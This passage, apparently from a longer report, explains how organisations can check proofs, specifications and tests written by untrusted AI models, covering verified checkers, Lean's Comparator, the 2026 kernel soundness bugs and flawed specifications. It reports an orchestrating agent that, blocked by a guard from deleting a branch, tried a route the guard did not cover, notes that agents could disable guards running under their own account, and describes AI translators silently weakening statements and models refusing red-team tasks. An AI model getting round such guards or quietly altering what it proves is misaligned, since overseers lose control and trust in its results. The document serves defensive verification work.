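Checking tools belong on the list as well. Philipp tested other people's software against the verified checkers and found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers. The errors in the proof checkers made them accept proofs of false claims. An organisation that relied on one of those checkers could have accepted a false certificate even if nobody had tampered with anything.

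Philipp attaches a list, called a trust manifest, to every artifact. It lists each unproved assumption in the proofs, each piece of unverified code on which the result depends, and each tool whose output nobody checks, with a reason for each. An automatic tool compares the assumptions in the proofs with the manifest and rejects the work if they differ. This is useful where banning such assumptions outright would be wrong, because some parts of a program, such as its network connections, can legitimately sit outside a proof. Philipp's earlier project had relied on written rules and human review for this reason.

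The manifest also shows how much a human has to read. Agents wrote about 132,000 lines of proofs and verified code, and a human reviews about 5,100 lines of specifications, roughly 4% as much. About 9,800 more lines are trusted without a proof or a human review, including the programs that read input files, the code that prints verdicts, and the tools that enforce the rules. Philipp relies on second implementations and on mutation testing, in which someone deliberately introduces small faults to see whether the tests detect them.

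One input-reading program had no second implementation. A review introduced 18 deliberate faults into it, and the agents' original tests missed 15 of them, including three that could have led the checker to accept a false claim. After the agents added 101 tests, the suite caught all 18. The list had named this program as trusted, so an organisation could have known to examine it first.

### The defects that Philipp's gates accepted

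Philipp tested the gates by running a fixed catalogue of planted defects through the real checks, one at a time. The original plan was to let AI agents attack the gates however they chose, but the models' safety training made them refuse or stop.

| Kind of defect | Planted | Accepted before fixes | Accepted after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False certificate | 5 | 0 | No fix needed |
| Fault in the translation from program to solver query | 39 | 0 | No fix needed |
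| Edit to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hidden verification bypass (an instruction to accept something unproved) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Vacuous test (one that passes whatever the code does) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| False verdict in trusted output code | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The verified checkers and the translation validator accepted none of 44 defects, but the rules and tools around them accepted 14 of 17. These tools were ordinary code, written by the same agents as everything else and tested less harshly than the checkers.

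The two zero-miss results deserve different amounts of trust. The certificate checker's five rejections out of five are compatible with a miss rate as high as 45%, by the bound from the previous section. Much stronger evidence comes from its proof, which covers every possible certificate, and from a larger trial in which it rejected all of about 3,200 bad certificates. The translation validator's 39 rejections are weaker evidence than they appear, because 36 of those defects came from the validator's own test suite. The validator had also accepted a false claim earlier in development, before the fourth review exposed the problem.

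Philipp traces the failures to six gaps. In three cases a protection existed but did not cover everything it was meant to, and in the other three there was no protection. One of the missing protections was a gate requiring someone to run the translation validator. The validator rejected every planted fault, but it ran only because the agents had instructions to run it. Philipp now blocks any change to a checker from the main branch unless a validation report exists for that exact version. An organisation can look for the same problem by asking, for each of its checks, what would happen if nobody ran it.

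A gate can also fail silently by accident. One of the pipeline's comparisons passed because it used the wrong file names and so compared no files. The agent responsible noticed and reported it. Regularly testing every gate with something it must reject would expose this kind of fault even if nobody noticed it.

The zeros in the last column come from rerunning the catalogue that Philipp had designed the fixes for, so they give little evidence about new variants. After the first fix to the output code, a reviewer from outside the pipeline produced two more variants, and both got through, bringing that row to three. The agent that coordinated the others wrote most of the catalogue, and nearly all the agents ran on the same model, so authors and reviewers could share a blind spot. Using different proof tools limits that risk for the proofs, but the specifications and reviews have no similar protection.

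The most serious limit is that the guards run under the same operating-system account as the agents. They stopped the attacks in the revised catalogue, but Philipp acknowledges that they would not stop an agent that set out to disable them. The orchestrating agent had no such aim, but when a guard refused to let it delete a leftover branch, it tried another route that the guard did not cover, and a separate permission system stopped it. Philipp leaves it to future work to move the guards outside the agents' account and to have an outside party sign approved changes. An organisation that already has a build platform at SLSA's third level could run its gates there and keep the frozen files in a repository that the model can read but not write to.

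## Checking a formal proof

Once an organisation's gates are out of an untrusted model's reach, formal proofs are the easiest kind of work to accept from that model. A formal proof includes every step, so a program can check it. Someone reading an ordinary proof has to fill in the steps the author skipped, and a confident tone can lead them to accept a step that doesn't hold.

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Most of the recent evidence concerns Lean, which *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes as the language of choice for AI-driven mathematics. Lean's main library, Mathlib, holds more than 250,000 theorems.

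### Searching and checking

The front end of a proof assistant helps someone find a proof. It reads their notation, fills in details and runs tactics, which are search programs that try to finish a step automatically. The assistant's kernel, a much smaller program, takes the finished proof with every step written out and checks each step against a fixed set of rules.

One such rule allows the step *B* if the proof has already established *A* and "if *A* then *B*". To apply it, the kernel only has to compare formulas. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a tactic or an AI model thought of the step, and however many wrong ones they tried first. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, so the kernel checks a proof much as a compiler checks that a function meant to return a number does return one.

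The kernel checks everything again, so a faulty or hostile front end can't make a false theorem pass. After a kernel bug in July 2026, some users suggested restricting Lean's metaprogramming, which lets a proof file run programs. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), called this restriction misguided because the part of the front end that builds proofs is "untrusted by design". An attacker could skip that part and write the compiled proof file directly, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs on its own.

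People lose this protection if they rely on the front end's success message. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0. The bug let one search command report success even though no theorem had passed the ordinary kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had this fault.

### A certificate worked in full

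Lean's full rules would take many pages, but the certificates that solvers produce follow the same principle and can be small enough to check by hand. Suppose an organisation asks a solver whether a certain attack on its system is possible. The attack needs values for two conditions, *x* and *y*, that make all four of these clauses true:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

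If the solver found such values, anyone could confirm them by substitution. Here it reports that none exist, and Philipp points out that this kind of answer leaves nothing to inspect. The solver therefore adds a two-step certificate. Each step states a new clause and gives a hint, which lists the earlier clauses to use, in order.

| Step | New clause | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
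| 5 | *x* | 1, 2 | Assumes that *x* is false. Clause 1 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 2 false. |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 forces *x* to be true. Clause 3 then forces *y* to be true, which makes clause 4 false. |

In step 5, assuming the opposite of the new clause leads to a contradiction, so the new clause follows from the earlier ones. Step 6 reaches a contradiction without assuming anything, so the earlier clauses imply the empty clause. The empty clause contains no alternatives, so it can never be true, and any formula that implies it is therefore unsolvable. This means the attack is impossible, at least if the four clauses describe it correctly.

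The checker never had to decide what to try next. With two variables, it could also have tried all four combinations of values, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. An older certificate format leaves out the hints, so its checkers have to search for the right clauses. Philipp notes that without search, a checker stays small enough for people to prove it correct.

A wrong hint can make the checker reject a valid step, but it can't make a false claim pass. If the hint for step 5 were 1, 3, the checker would assume that *x* is false, conclude from clause 1 that *y* is true, and find that clause 3 is true as well. It would find no contradiction and reject the certificate, even though *x* follows from the clauses. If clause 4 were missing, the claim that the clauses can't all be true would be false, since setting both conditions to true would satisfy the other three. No certificate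 could then pass, because each accepted step adds only what follows from the clauses before it, and a contradiction doesn't follow from clauses that can all be true together.

Certificates for real problems can be large, up to 4.6 GB in Philipp's tests. Even so, the checker that had been proved correct ran as fast on one processor thread as the fastest unproved checker, and with eight threads it took 38% of that checker's time.

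### Accepting a proof from an untrusted author

Lean's guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For high-risk cases, among which it lists "unaligned AI", it recommends Comparator, a checking tool from the organisation that develops Lean. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator* sets out a procedure that an organisation could follow with other proof assistants too:

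1. Someone trusted writes the statement in a file of its own, with a placeholder where the proof will go.
2. Comparator builds the author's file in a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs while it builds.
3. It exports both files to a plain format and confirms that the author's theorem, and every definition the theorem uses, are identical to the trusted ones.
4. It rejects the proof if it depends on an unfinished step or on an axiom outside an approved list.
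5. It replays the author's whole file through the kernel from scratch.
6. If the organisation switches this option on, it also runs nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

Lean's developers warn against building the author's file before running Comparator, because a hostile file could change the trusted statement. None of the steps shows whether the statement matches what the organisation meant, which needs a separate check.

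An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's logic has three standard axioms, and nearly all Mathlib-style mathematics needs no others. Lean also records every unfinished step as an axiom, so the list of axioms reveals both gaps and unwelcome assumptions. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits used a bug outside the kernel to write a short, bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's editor displayed its usual signs of success, but the list of axioms included one beyond the standard three.

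That entry came from native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. This can be much faster than checking the calculation step by step, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend forbidding native evaluation or carefully restricting it. A ban also rejects some proofs that use it honestly, and their authors then have to find a slower method.

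Comparator can also let the proof's author supply a definition, such as the number that answers a question. Lean's developers say that somebody must then check the definition separately, because the author can choose one that makes the theorem trivial. An organisation can often avoid this by asking a narrower question. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) does this for the problem of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the paper uses three fixed statements to prove or disprove, one for each value, instead of letting the AI fill in a number.

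Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark consists of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. An AI system is credited with solving one only if Comparator accepts its proof. The AI works in one container, where it can change anything, including its copies of Lean and Mathlib. Only its source text leaves that container. A second container holds a clean copy of Lean and runs Comparator. Neither container has network access. Adamczewski and Bloom still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox.

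The best of five AI systems solved 3% of the problems, or about two, and the others solved none. The five systems made about 340 attempts in total, so a check that wrongly accepted even 1% of the failures would have added about three false solutions to the two real ones.

### What the check costs

Xin and colleagues timed Comparator on 1,000 requests from users of their proof-checking service. The median request took 95.7 seconds, which costs about 13 cents at an invented price of $5 per machine-hour. GDPval estimates that an expert's review costs $86. In the running example, a 13-cent check with a 0.1% miss rate would raise the result from +$435 to about +$485 per artifact. About 6% of the requests got no verdict within the ten-minute limit, so an organisation would have to allow more time or refuse those proofs.

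The service's own check took a median of 0.97 seconds. It compares the statement and rejects unfinished steps and extra axioms, but it doesn't replay the proof from scratch. The two checks agreed on all 938 requests for which Comparator reached a verdict, including 880 rejections. The service's check probably has a miss rate below 0.34% on similar requests, by the bound used earlier for planted flaws.

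That figure is weak evidence of how the quick check would perform against an adversary. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that someone can deliberately write a bad proof that passes the quick check and fails stricter ones, and recommend the stricter checks for untrusted outside code. A model could reasonably use the quick check hundreds of times while drafting, as long as the organisation runs Comparator on the final proof.

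Replaying large bodies of proof also takes little processor time. In Lean's *Kernel Arena*, a public comparison of proof checkers, the official kernel checks all of Mathlib in 33.7 minutes of processor time, or roughly eight milliseconds per theorem, using 9.9 GB of memory. Nanoda, another checker, takes 16 minutes, and the fastest takes about one.

Certifying and validating Philipp's 3,726 solver queries took about as long as the original verification, but the ratio varied a lot between programs. Certification took about seven times as long as verification for one program and a little over half as long for another.

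The computing power needed to check a formal proof can become an obstacle, as it did with the largest Lean proof so far. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a proof of the theorem that runs to 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a community project to formalise the same theorem, tried to compile the proof on his own machine and quickly ran out of memory. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, he says he told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, and the proof compiled. This took nearly twenty times as long as compiling Mathlib, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

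A large proof is easier to check in pieces, but separate checks can't rule out a circular argument, in which each of two theorems relies on the other. The agents worked on a platform that checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems it relied on were true. About 30,000 pieces had passed when the platform marked the final theorem as proved. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's timeline of the project, quotes an agent telling colleagues that the result still needed an independent recheck. This meant recompiling everything from source elsewhere, matching each proof to its statement, and confirming that no dependencies were circular. The agent expected a first result about eleven hours later, followed by a kernel replay. The finished proof uses only the three standard axioms, and both Comparator and nanoda accepted it.

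Human checking of comparable work takes far longer. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages. Several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles then spent a year trying to close. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a competition for AI systems in which thirty expert referees reviewed 39 proofs written in ordinary language, with two or three referees for each proof. The organisers have to repeat that effort for every new system.

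Formal proof shifts much of this work to the author, who has to write out everything a human reader would have taken for granted. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument and still fail to formalise it, perhaps because Mathlib lacks a standard result the argument needs. The organisation then loses good work and the money it spent on the attempt.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

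All of this relies on the kernel. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found a series of soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, which could let it accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to undermine every result, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1, dated 22 July 2026, describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from the model GPT-5.6 Sol. An author could exploit it only by running a program in the same process as the kernel, which Comparator doesn't allow.

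Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but it contained no unfinished steps and the kernel accepted it. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour later. De Moura attributes the bug to a missing check in the program and says Lean's underlying theory is sound.

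This bug could be exploited even through Comparator, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026). An outdated version of nanoda accepted the disproof too. Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but that version had an unrelated one, and the disproof exploited both. The fix for nanoda's bug had come out a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

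Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with a model specialised in cybersecurity, and they fixed several more mistakes. Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, dated 14 September 2026, list three further soundness bugs that Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models, two in the kernel and one in the software it runs on.

| Bug | Would nanoda have rejected the bad proof? |
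|---|---|
| 22 July | Not reported |
| 28 July (Collatz) | Yes in the current version, no in a week-old one |
| Mistakes from the first OpenAI search | Yes, all of them |
| September, comparing expressions | Yes |
| September, a missing check on types | No |
| September, memory handling | Yes |

These bugs matter more when an untrusted model writes the proof than they do for most users of Lean. According to the September notes, all three needed "a deliberately constructed input rather than ordinary source code". An honest author would almost never trigger one by accident, but an adversary might look for one, and a model that can prove hard theorems may also be good at finding bugs. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the July fix, suggested that the two bugs were found so close together because models strong enough to find them had become available.

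The kernel gets stronger with each bug discovered. Lean's developers have added defensive checks as well as fixes, and the tests for the Collatz bug are now in the Kernel Arena, where they will expose the same mistake in any other checker. Defenders can also use the same models as attackers. But none of this shows how many bugs remain. The first OpenAI search missed the bugs that turned up in September. A long period in which equally determined searches found nothing would be better evidence that few remain.

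The other reply is that two independent checkers rarely share a bug. The table mostly supports this, with one clear exception in September. But an adversary can look for one unfixed bug in each checker and write a proof that uses both, as the Collatz disproof did. Two checkers that each miss one bad proof in a hundred may therefore together miss more than one in ten thousand. Updating the checkers promptly matters as much as having a second one, because it shortens the time in which both have unfixed bugs.

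Checkers can also be only partly independent of each other. Lean4lean, a third checker, had the Collatz bug too, because its developers had copied the official kernel's method for the part that contained it. But Lean's developers believe lean4lean was free of the September bug that nanoda shared. By these accounts, current versions of all three together would have stopped every bad proof whose result with nanoda is known. Adding lean4lean takes little computation, about 40 minutes of processor time for Mathlib.

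The Kernel Arena can help an organisation choose a proof checker. It tests more than thirty of them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda reject all 97, while several others accept at least one invalid proof, and one of those accepts six. The perfect scores are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because the tests are public and some cover bugs that developers have already fixed.

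Disagreement between independent kernels can expose a bug that neither would catch alone, according to Lean's June 2026 slides. It can also suggest that the model deliberately exploited a bug, because ordinary proofs hardly ever trigger one. An organisation that sees one checker accept a proof and another reject it should find out why before it accepts anything else from the same model. Sometimes the explanation is harmless, such as a feature that one checker doesn't support.

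A quick look at the source can also help. Buzzard had an AI agent list every line of the Fermat proof that was neither a definition nor a proof. It listed about 100 of the 13 million lines, and he read them and found that they defined a convenience tactic. He concluded that a hidden exploit was extremely unlikely. An organisation could also refuse any proof that contains such lines without a good reason, but by de Moura's argument, the kernel still can't depend on this filter.

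Proving the kernel correct would be a more lasting remedy. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project is working on this, but its proof doesn't yet cover the part of Lean's logic where the Collatz bug was. De Moura says that completing that part of the proof would have revealed the bug. Solver certificates have much simpler rules, which makes their checkers easier to prove correct, and Philipp's checkers already have such proofs. When a question fits the simpler format, an organisation can get a stronger check by asking for a certificate instead of a Lean proof.

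The organisation can also keep every proof it accepts and recheck them all whenever a kernel fix comes out, which it cannot do with a human reviewer's approvals. It may therefore discover a false acceptance months later with little effort. Until then, only containment, such as a cap on payments, limits the harm.

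## Checking that the proved statement says what was meant

Even a proof checker with no bugs would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, so someone also has to decide whether to accept the specification itself. In the running example, a 13-cent proof check that misses 0.1% of subtly bad artifacts gives a result of about +$485 per artifact. If 10% of the bad artifacts also satisfy the specification, because nobody thought to rule out their flaws, the result falls to −$514. It stays positive only if that share is below about 4.9%.

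### Statements that are false and statements that are empty

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is 3 or more. On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but lets *a*, *b* and *c* be any natural numbers (ℕ), which in Lean include 0. The statement is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because a statement only has to be well formed to compile. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the version that Anthropic's agents proved, which adds the conditions 0 < *a*, 0 < *b* and 0 < *c*.

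Buzzard's misstatement would do little harm, because no proof of it could pass a sound checker. Someone would waste effort trying to prove it and eventually ask why the proof fails. A misstatement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous, because its proof passes and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article for the company Runtime Verification, gives an example from the benchmark FaithformBench. An AI system had to translate a deliberately wrong step into Lean, "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system made *x* a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Because the premise is never true, the whole statement is true whatever number it ends with. Every specially trained translator tested on FaithformBench made silent changes like this, and the problem was worst in those that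 were best at translating correct statements.

Compiling is weak evidence that a translation is faithful. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful, so about a third of those that compiled were unfaithful.

A program can easily find some of these faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks gave 4,833 warnings and, for 398 of them, produced proof of a fault, such as a counterexample or contradictory premises. Many problems appear in several versions, so these numbers don't give an error rate. One statement was meant to describe a smallest period, so it required that no smaller number be a period. But its definitions always counted zero as a period, so no positive number could qualify. Lean's arithmetic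 can also surprise people, since for natural numbers 2 − 3 and division by zero both give 0.

### What OpenAI's Lean files state

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large release of mathematics by an internal AI model. Buzzard writes on Xena that the release contained 722 papers, and that 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published some formalisations before they were complete. Paper 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. A reader who knew only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily think that Lean had checked a proof of the whole conjecture.

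A formal theorem that proves less than its paper claims can still be enough. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to that sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean theorem states that the conjecture is false, which requires only one counterexample. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but OpenAI's release note says the Lean theorem does not cover that claim. Someone who needs only the disproof can rely on Lean, but mathematicians still have to read the papers to check the claim of infinitely many counterexamples.

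The headline may also use words that the author has defined elsewhere. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis. An author can also redefine the natural numbers, so that a line looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something different. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the library's statements of several famous theorems and conjectures. For anything else, the guide requires a Lean expert to confirm that the statement matches the claim.

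That can be a lot of reading. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. In the company Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which around 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

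He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for honest mistakes, because a wrong definition of one group would probably make the classification false and so impossible to prove. But an author who controls the definitions can adjust them until the statement can be proved. If an untrusted model wrote both the definitions and the proof, the proof is much weaker evidence.

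### The Navier-Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page paper on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with a Lean proof. The result is that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that the AI agents worked for 88 hours and that writing and checking the Lean version took another 17.

 

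In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean proof and found that in places they contain different arguments. They accept that Lean shows the formal theorem to be correct, but they object to treating the Lean proof as a check of the written one.

One of their examples is Lemma 8.6, which bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution. The paper's bound uses *m* + 4 derivatives of the input function, while the closest Lean theorems need *m* + 5, so they don't prove the paper's stronger version. In a later step about pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. A chatbot pointed out each mismatch in under four minutes, but Bastounis and colleagues describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming.

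Such differences arise because an AI system can keep revising its translation until Lean accepts some proof of the theorem, even if that proof no longer follows the original. Bastounis and colleagues show this with an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1 and the expression is 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The Lean proof showed that the theorem was true, but it didn't support the user's argument.

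In OpenAI's defence, the company promises in its repository formalisations of the "results presented in" its papers, which need not mean every lemma and step. A weaker lemma isn't a flaw in a formal proof if it is strong enough to prove the theorem. Asher found similar differences between Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the papers behind it, but none of these differences established an error in the proof or the papers. Bastounis and his co-authors also don't say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

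They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether a program halts, because the translator has to resolve every ambiguity. Christiano's answer to Wentworth applies here too, because nobody has to accept arbitrary text. A reader can send an ambiguous sentence back for rewriting.

The mismatch makes no difference to an organisation that needs only the final theorem. One that wants to use Lemma 8.6 as the paper states it should ask for a formal proof of exactly that lemma or have an expert check the written proof.

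### Flaws that a specification permits

The invoice program's specification requires only that the program make at most one payment per invoice number. A program that pays ten times the amount owed can satisfy it, and so can one that never pays anyone or one that sends a copy of the ledger to a stranger. Someone could write a valid proof that any of these programs meets the specification.

Philipp identifies the same weakness in the specification of a certificate checker. The specification requires soundness, meaning that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the solver's claim is true. It doesn't limit what the checker may reject, so a checker that refused some valid certificates would still satisfy it. A checker that copied its input somewhere else would also satisfy it. Philipp built neither checker, but the argument depends only on the wording of the theorem. Apart from benchmarks,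 only 14 worked examples required the checker to accept a certificate.

The harm from these flaws depends on how the checker is used. A wrongly refused certificate might delay an urgent security fix, while a copied input might expose a customer's data. To rule out wrong refusals, Philipp suggests proving completeness, which here means that the checker accepts every valid certificate. Ruling out leaks requires an argument that the program has no hidden way to send data out. Running the checker without network access would also limit the harm from leaks.

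A specification can also fail to match the real program. If a model reads some code and writes a simplified version in a formal language, a proof about the simplified version may not apply to the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which Claude had to specify how etcd, a data store, implements Raft, a method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little in common with etcd's code. Across leading models, specifications in this test scored near 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the code. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using a mechanical translator where possible. An option that takes less work is to run the formal version and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results.

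### Six reviews of one specification

The specification that failed four of its six reviews in Philipp's pipeline was a semantics, a formal account of what a program means just before a tool turns it into solver queries. AI agents wrote both the semantics and a validator that compares each query with it. The validator reported full success every time, but it couldn't have detected most of the errors because they were in the semantics itself.

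According to Philipp, the reviewers found that the semantics allowed false assumptions and confused some names with others. The false claim that got through in the fourth review relied on two programs splitting the same text into symbols differently. Philipp then made both programs follow the same rules, and they agreed on a million random inputs and a million altered ones.

This is good evidence that independent review finds errors that the authors' own tools miss, but weaker evidence that no errors remain, because the AI reviewers could miss the same kinds of errors as the authors.

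Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, also found that errors survive in what people ask for, at the "statement and design layer". Without reading any of the proofs, Hickey directed AI agents for five weeks as they wrote mathematics, a compiler and a processor design. The project's log lists 256 caught errors, but no incorrect proof entered the record.

We can't tell from the log how the errors divide between kinds, because Hickey classified only the first 78 and makes no claim about which kind dominates. The kernel also blocks incorrect proofs before anyone can record them, so the errors that get past it must be outside the proofs. But the kernel does the same for any organisation that accepts machine-checked proofs, so its reviewers' time is better spent on statements than on proofs.

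### Reviewing a specification before freezing it

An organisation could review the invoice specification like this:

1. Someone who knows what the company wants writes it down in ordinary language before any code exists. Hickey does this because a specification written afterwards only describes the code.
2. A reviewer reads the headline and then every definition it uses, back to a library that people have already checked. If the definition of "same invoice number" treats "0042" and "42" as different, the headline can be perfect and the company can still pay twice.
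3. The reviewer tries small cases, such as an empty ledger, a single payment and a payment of zero. At least one realistic case must satisfy all the premises, which would have exposed the problem with 3ˣ = 5.
4. People and AI models look for counterexamples, both bad programs that the specification allows and good ones that it forbids. The program that pays ten times the sum is one.
5. Someone tries to prove consequences that ought to follow, for example that total payments never exceed the total of approved invoices. This fails for the original specification, because it has no limit on amounts.
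6. The reviewer demands completeness, so that the program must pay every approved invoice, and asks what else the program may do.
7. The organisation freezes the result and keeps the counterexamples as tests.

After this, the specification might require exactly one payment of the approved amount to the approved supplier for each approved invoice, with no other payments and no data sent anywhere else.

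Small cases can provide a lot of evidence that a specification is correct when another program can supply the expected answers. For a different specification, Philipp used the formal definitions to compute the answers to 615 tiny logic programs, and an existing solver gave the same answer for every one. Counterexamples are useful even when an untrusted model finds them, as Christiano argued about security holes.

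Hickey's agents also write simpler versions of the statements they have proved. Lean checks that the full statement implies the simpler one, so a reader who understands only the simpler statement can't believe more than was proved. If the simpler statement covers everything the organisation needs, nobody has to understand the full one.

None of these steps proves that a specification matches what people want, and Philipp says that nothing can. Even published standards contain mistakes. In a standard for solvers, Philipp found one definition with a misplaced parenthesis and another that, read literally, disagreed with a widely used solver on 12,867 inputs. An organisation that copies a definition from a standard should still test it on small cases.

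### Who drafts it and what reading costs

An untrusted model may draft a specification if a person who knows what was meant can read all of it, including the definitions, and decides whether to accept it. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes a similar division of work, in which a human guides the definitions and statements while an AI model writes the Lean code.

AI reviewers can add to the human reading but shouldn't replace it. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies programs. If the definitions are too long for anyone to read, the organisation can ask for a narrower statement that relies on fewer of them.

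People can learn to read formal statements fairly quickly. Taylor, a mathematician who believes he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, says about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that the formal versions of his own papers were correct. He already knew what those papers meant, so a reader who has to work out what someone else meant will probably need longer.

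People can rarely read every line of an AI-written project. In one period of nearly five days, Hickey was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes while the agents added about 57,000 lines of Lean. That is about 2.4 seconds per line, which was enough only because Hickey looked at statements and designs and let the kernel check the proofs. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods, and the 37 hours count all the time Hickey was present, whether or not Hickey was paying attention, so another organisation could need much more or less time.

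The definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups run to 5,600 lines. At two lines a minute, a speed assumed for illustration, reading them would take about 47 hours. GDPval's figures imply a cost of about $47 an hour, so the reading would cost roughly $2,200. That is far too much to spend on a single $500 patch, but if 1,000 patches relied on one frozen specification of that length, the reading would cost $2.20 per patch. A mistake in the specification would affect all 1,000 patches, so paying a second person to read it independently, for another $2.20 per patch, could easily be worthwhile.

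## Checking tests

Most programs have no formal proof, so people check them with tests. A test has three parts: a setup that prepares a situation, an input to the code, and a test oracle that defines the correct result. In a test of the invoice program, the setup could create an empty ledger, the input could be one invoice submitted twice, and the oracle could be the rule that the program pays the first submission and refuses the second.

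An organisation uses tests to decide which code to accept, so a bad test from an untrusted model can later let bad code through or block a correct fix. This risk is easy to miss because a test is often only ten lines long, runs in seconds, and seldom reaches customers.

That delayed harm can be large. In the running example, the check misses 0.1% of subtly bad patches. If the check relies on a set of tests and one bad test raises the miss rate to 1%, the expected loss rises by $90 per patch (1% × 0.9% × $1,000,000), or $90,000 over 1,000 patches.

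### Four tests of one function

Suppose a manager must approve any payment of $1,000 or more. A function takes an amount in whole dollars and returns true if the payment needs approval. The correct version checks whether *amount* ≥ 1000. A faulty version checks whether *amount* > 1000, so a payment of exactly $1,000 is not flagged for approval.

| Test | What its oracle expects | Faulty version | Correct version |
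|---|---|---|---|
| Good | True for $1,000 | Fails | Passes |
| Fault-enforcing | False for $1,000 | Passes | Fails |
| Vacuous | The same answer both times for $1,000 | Passes | Passes |
| Incomplete | True for $5,000 | Passes | Passes |

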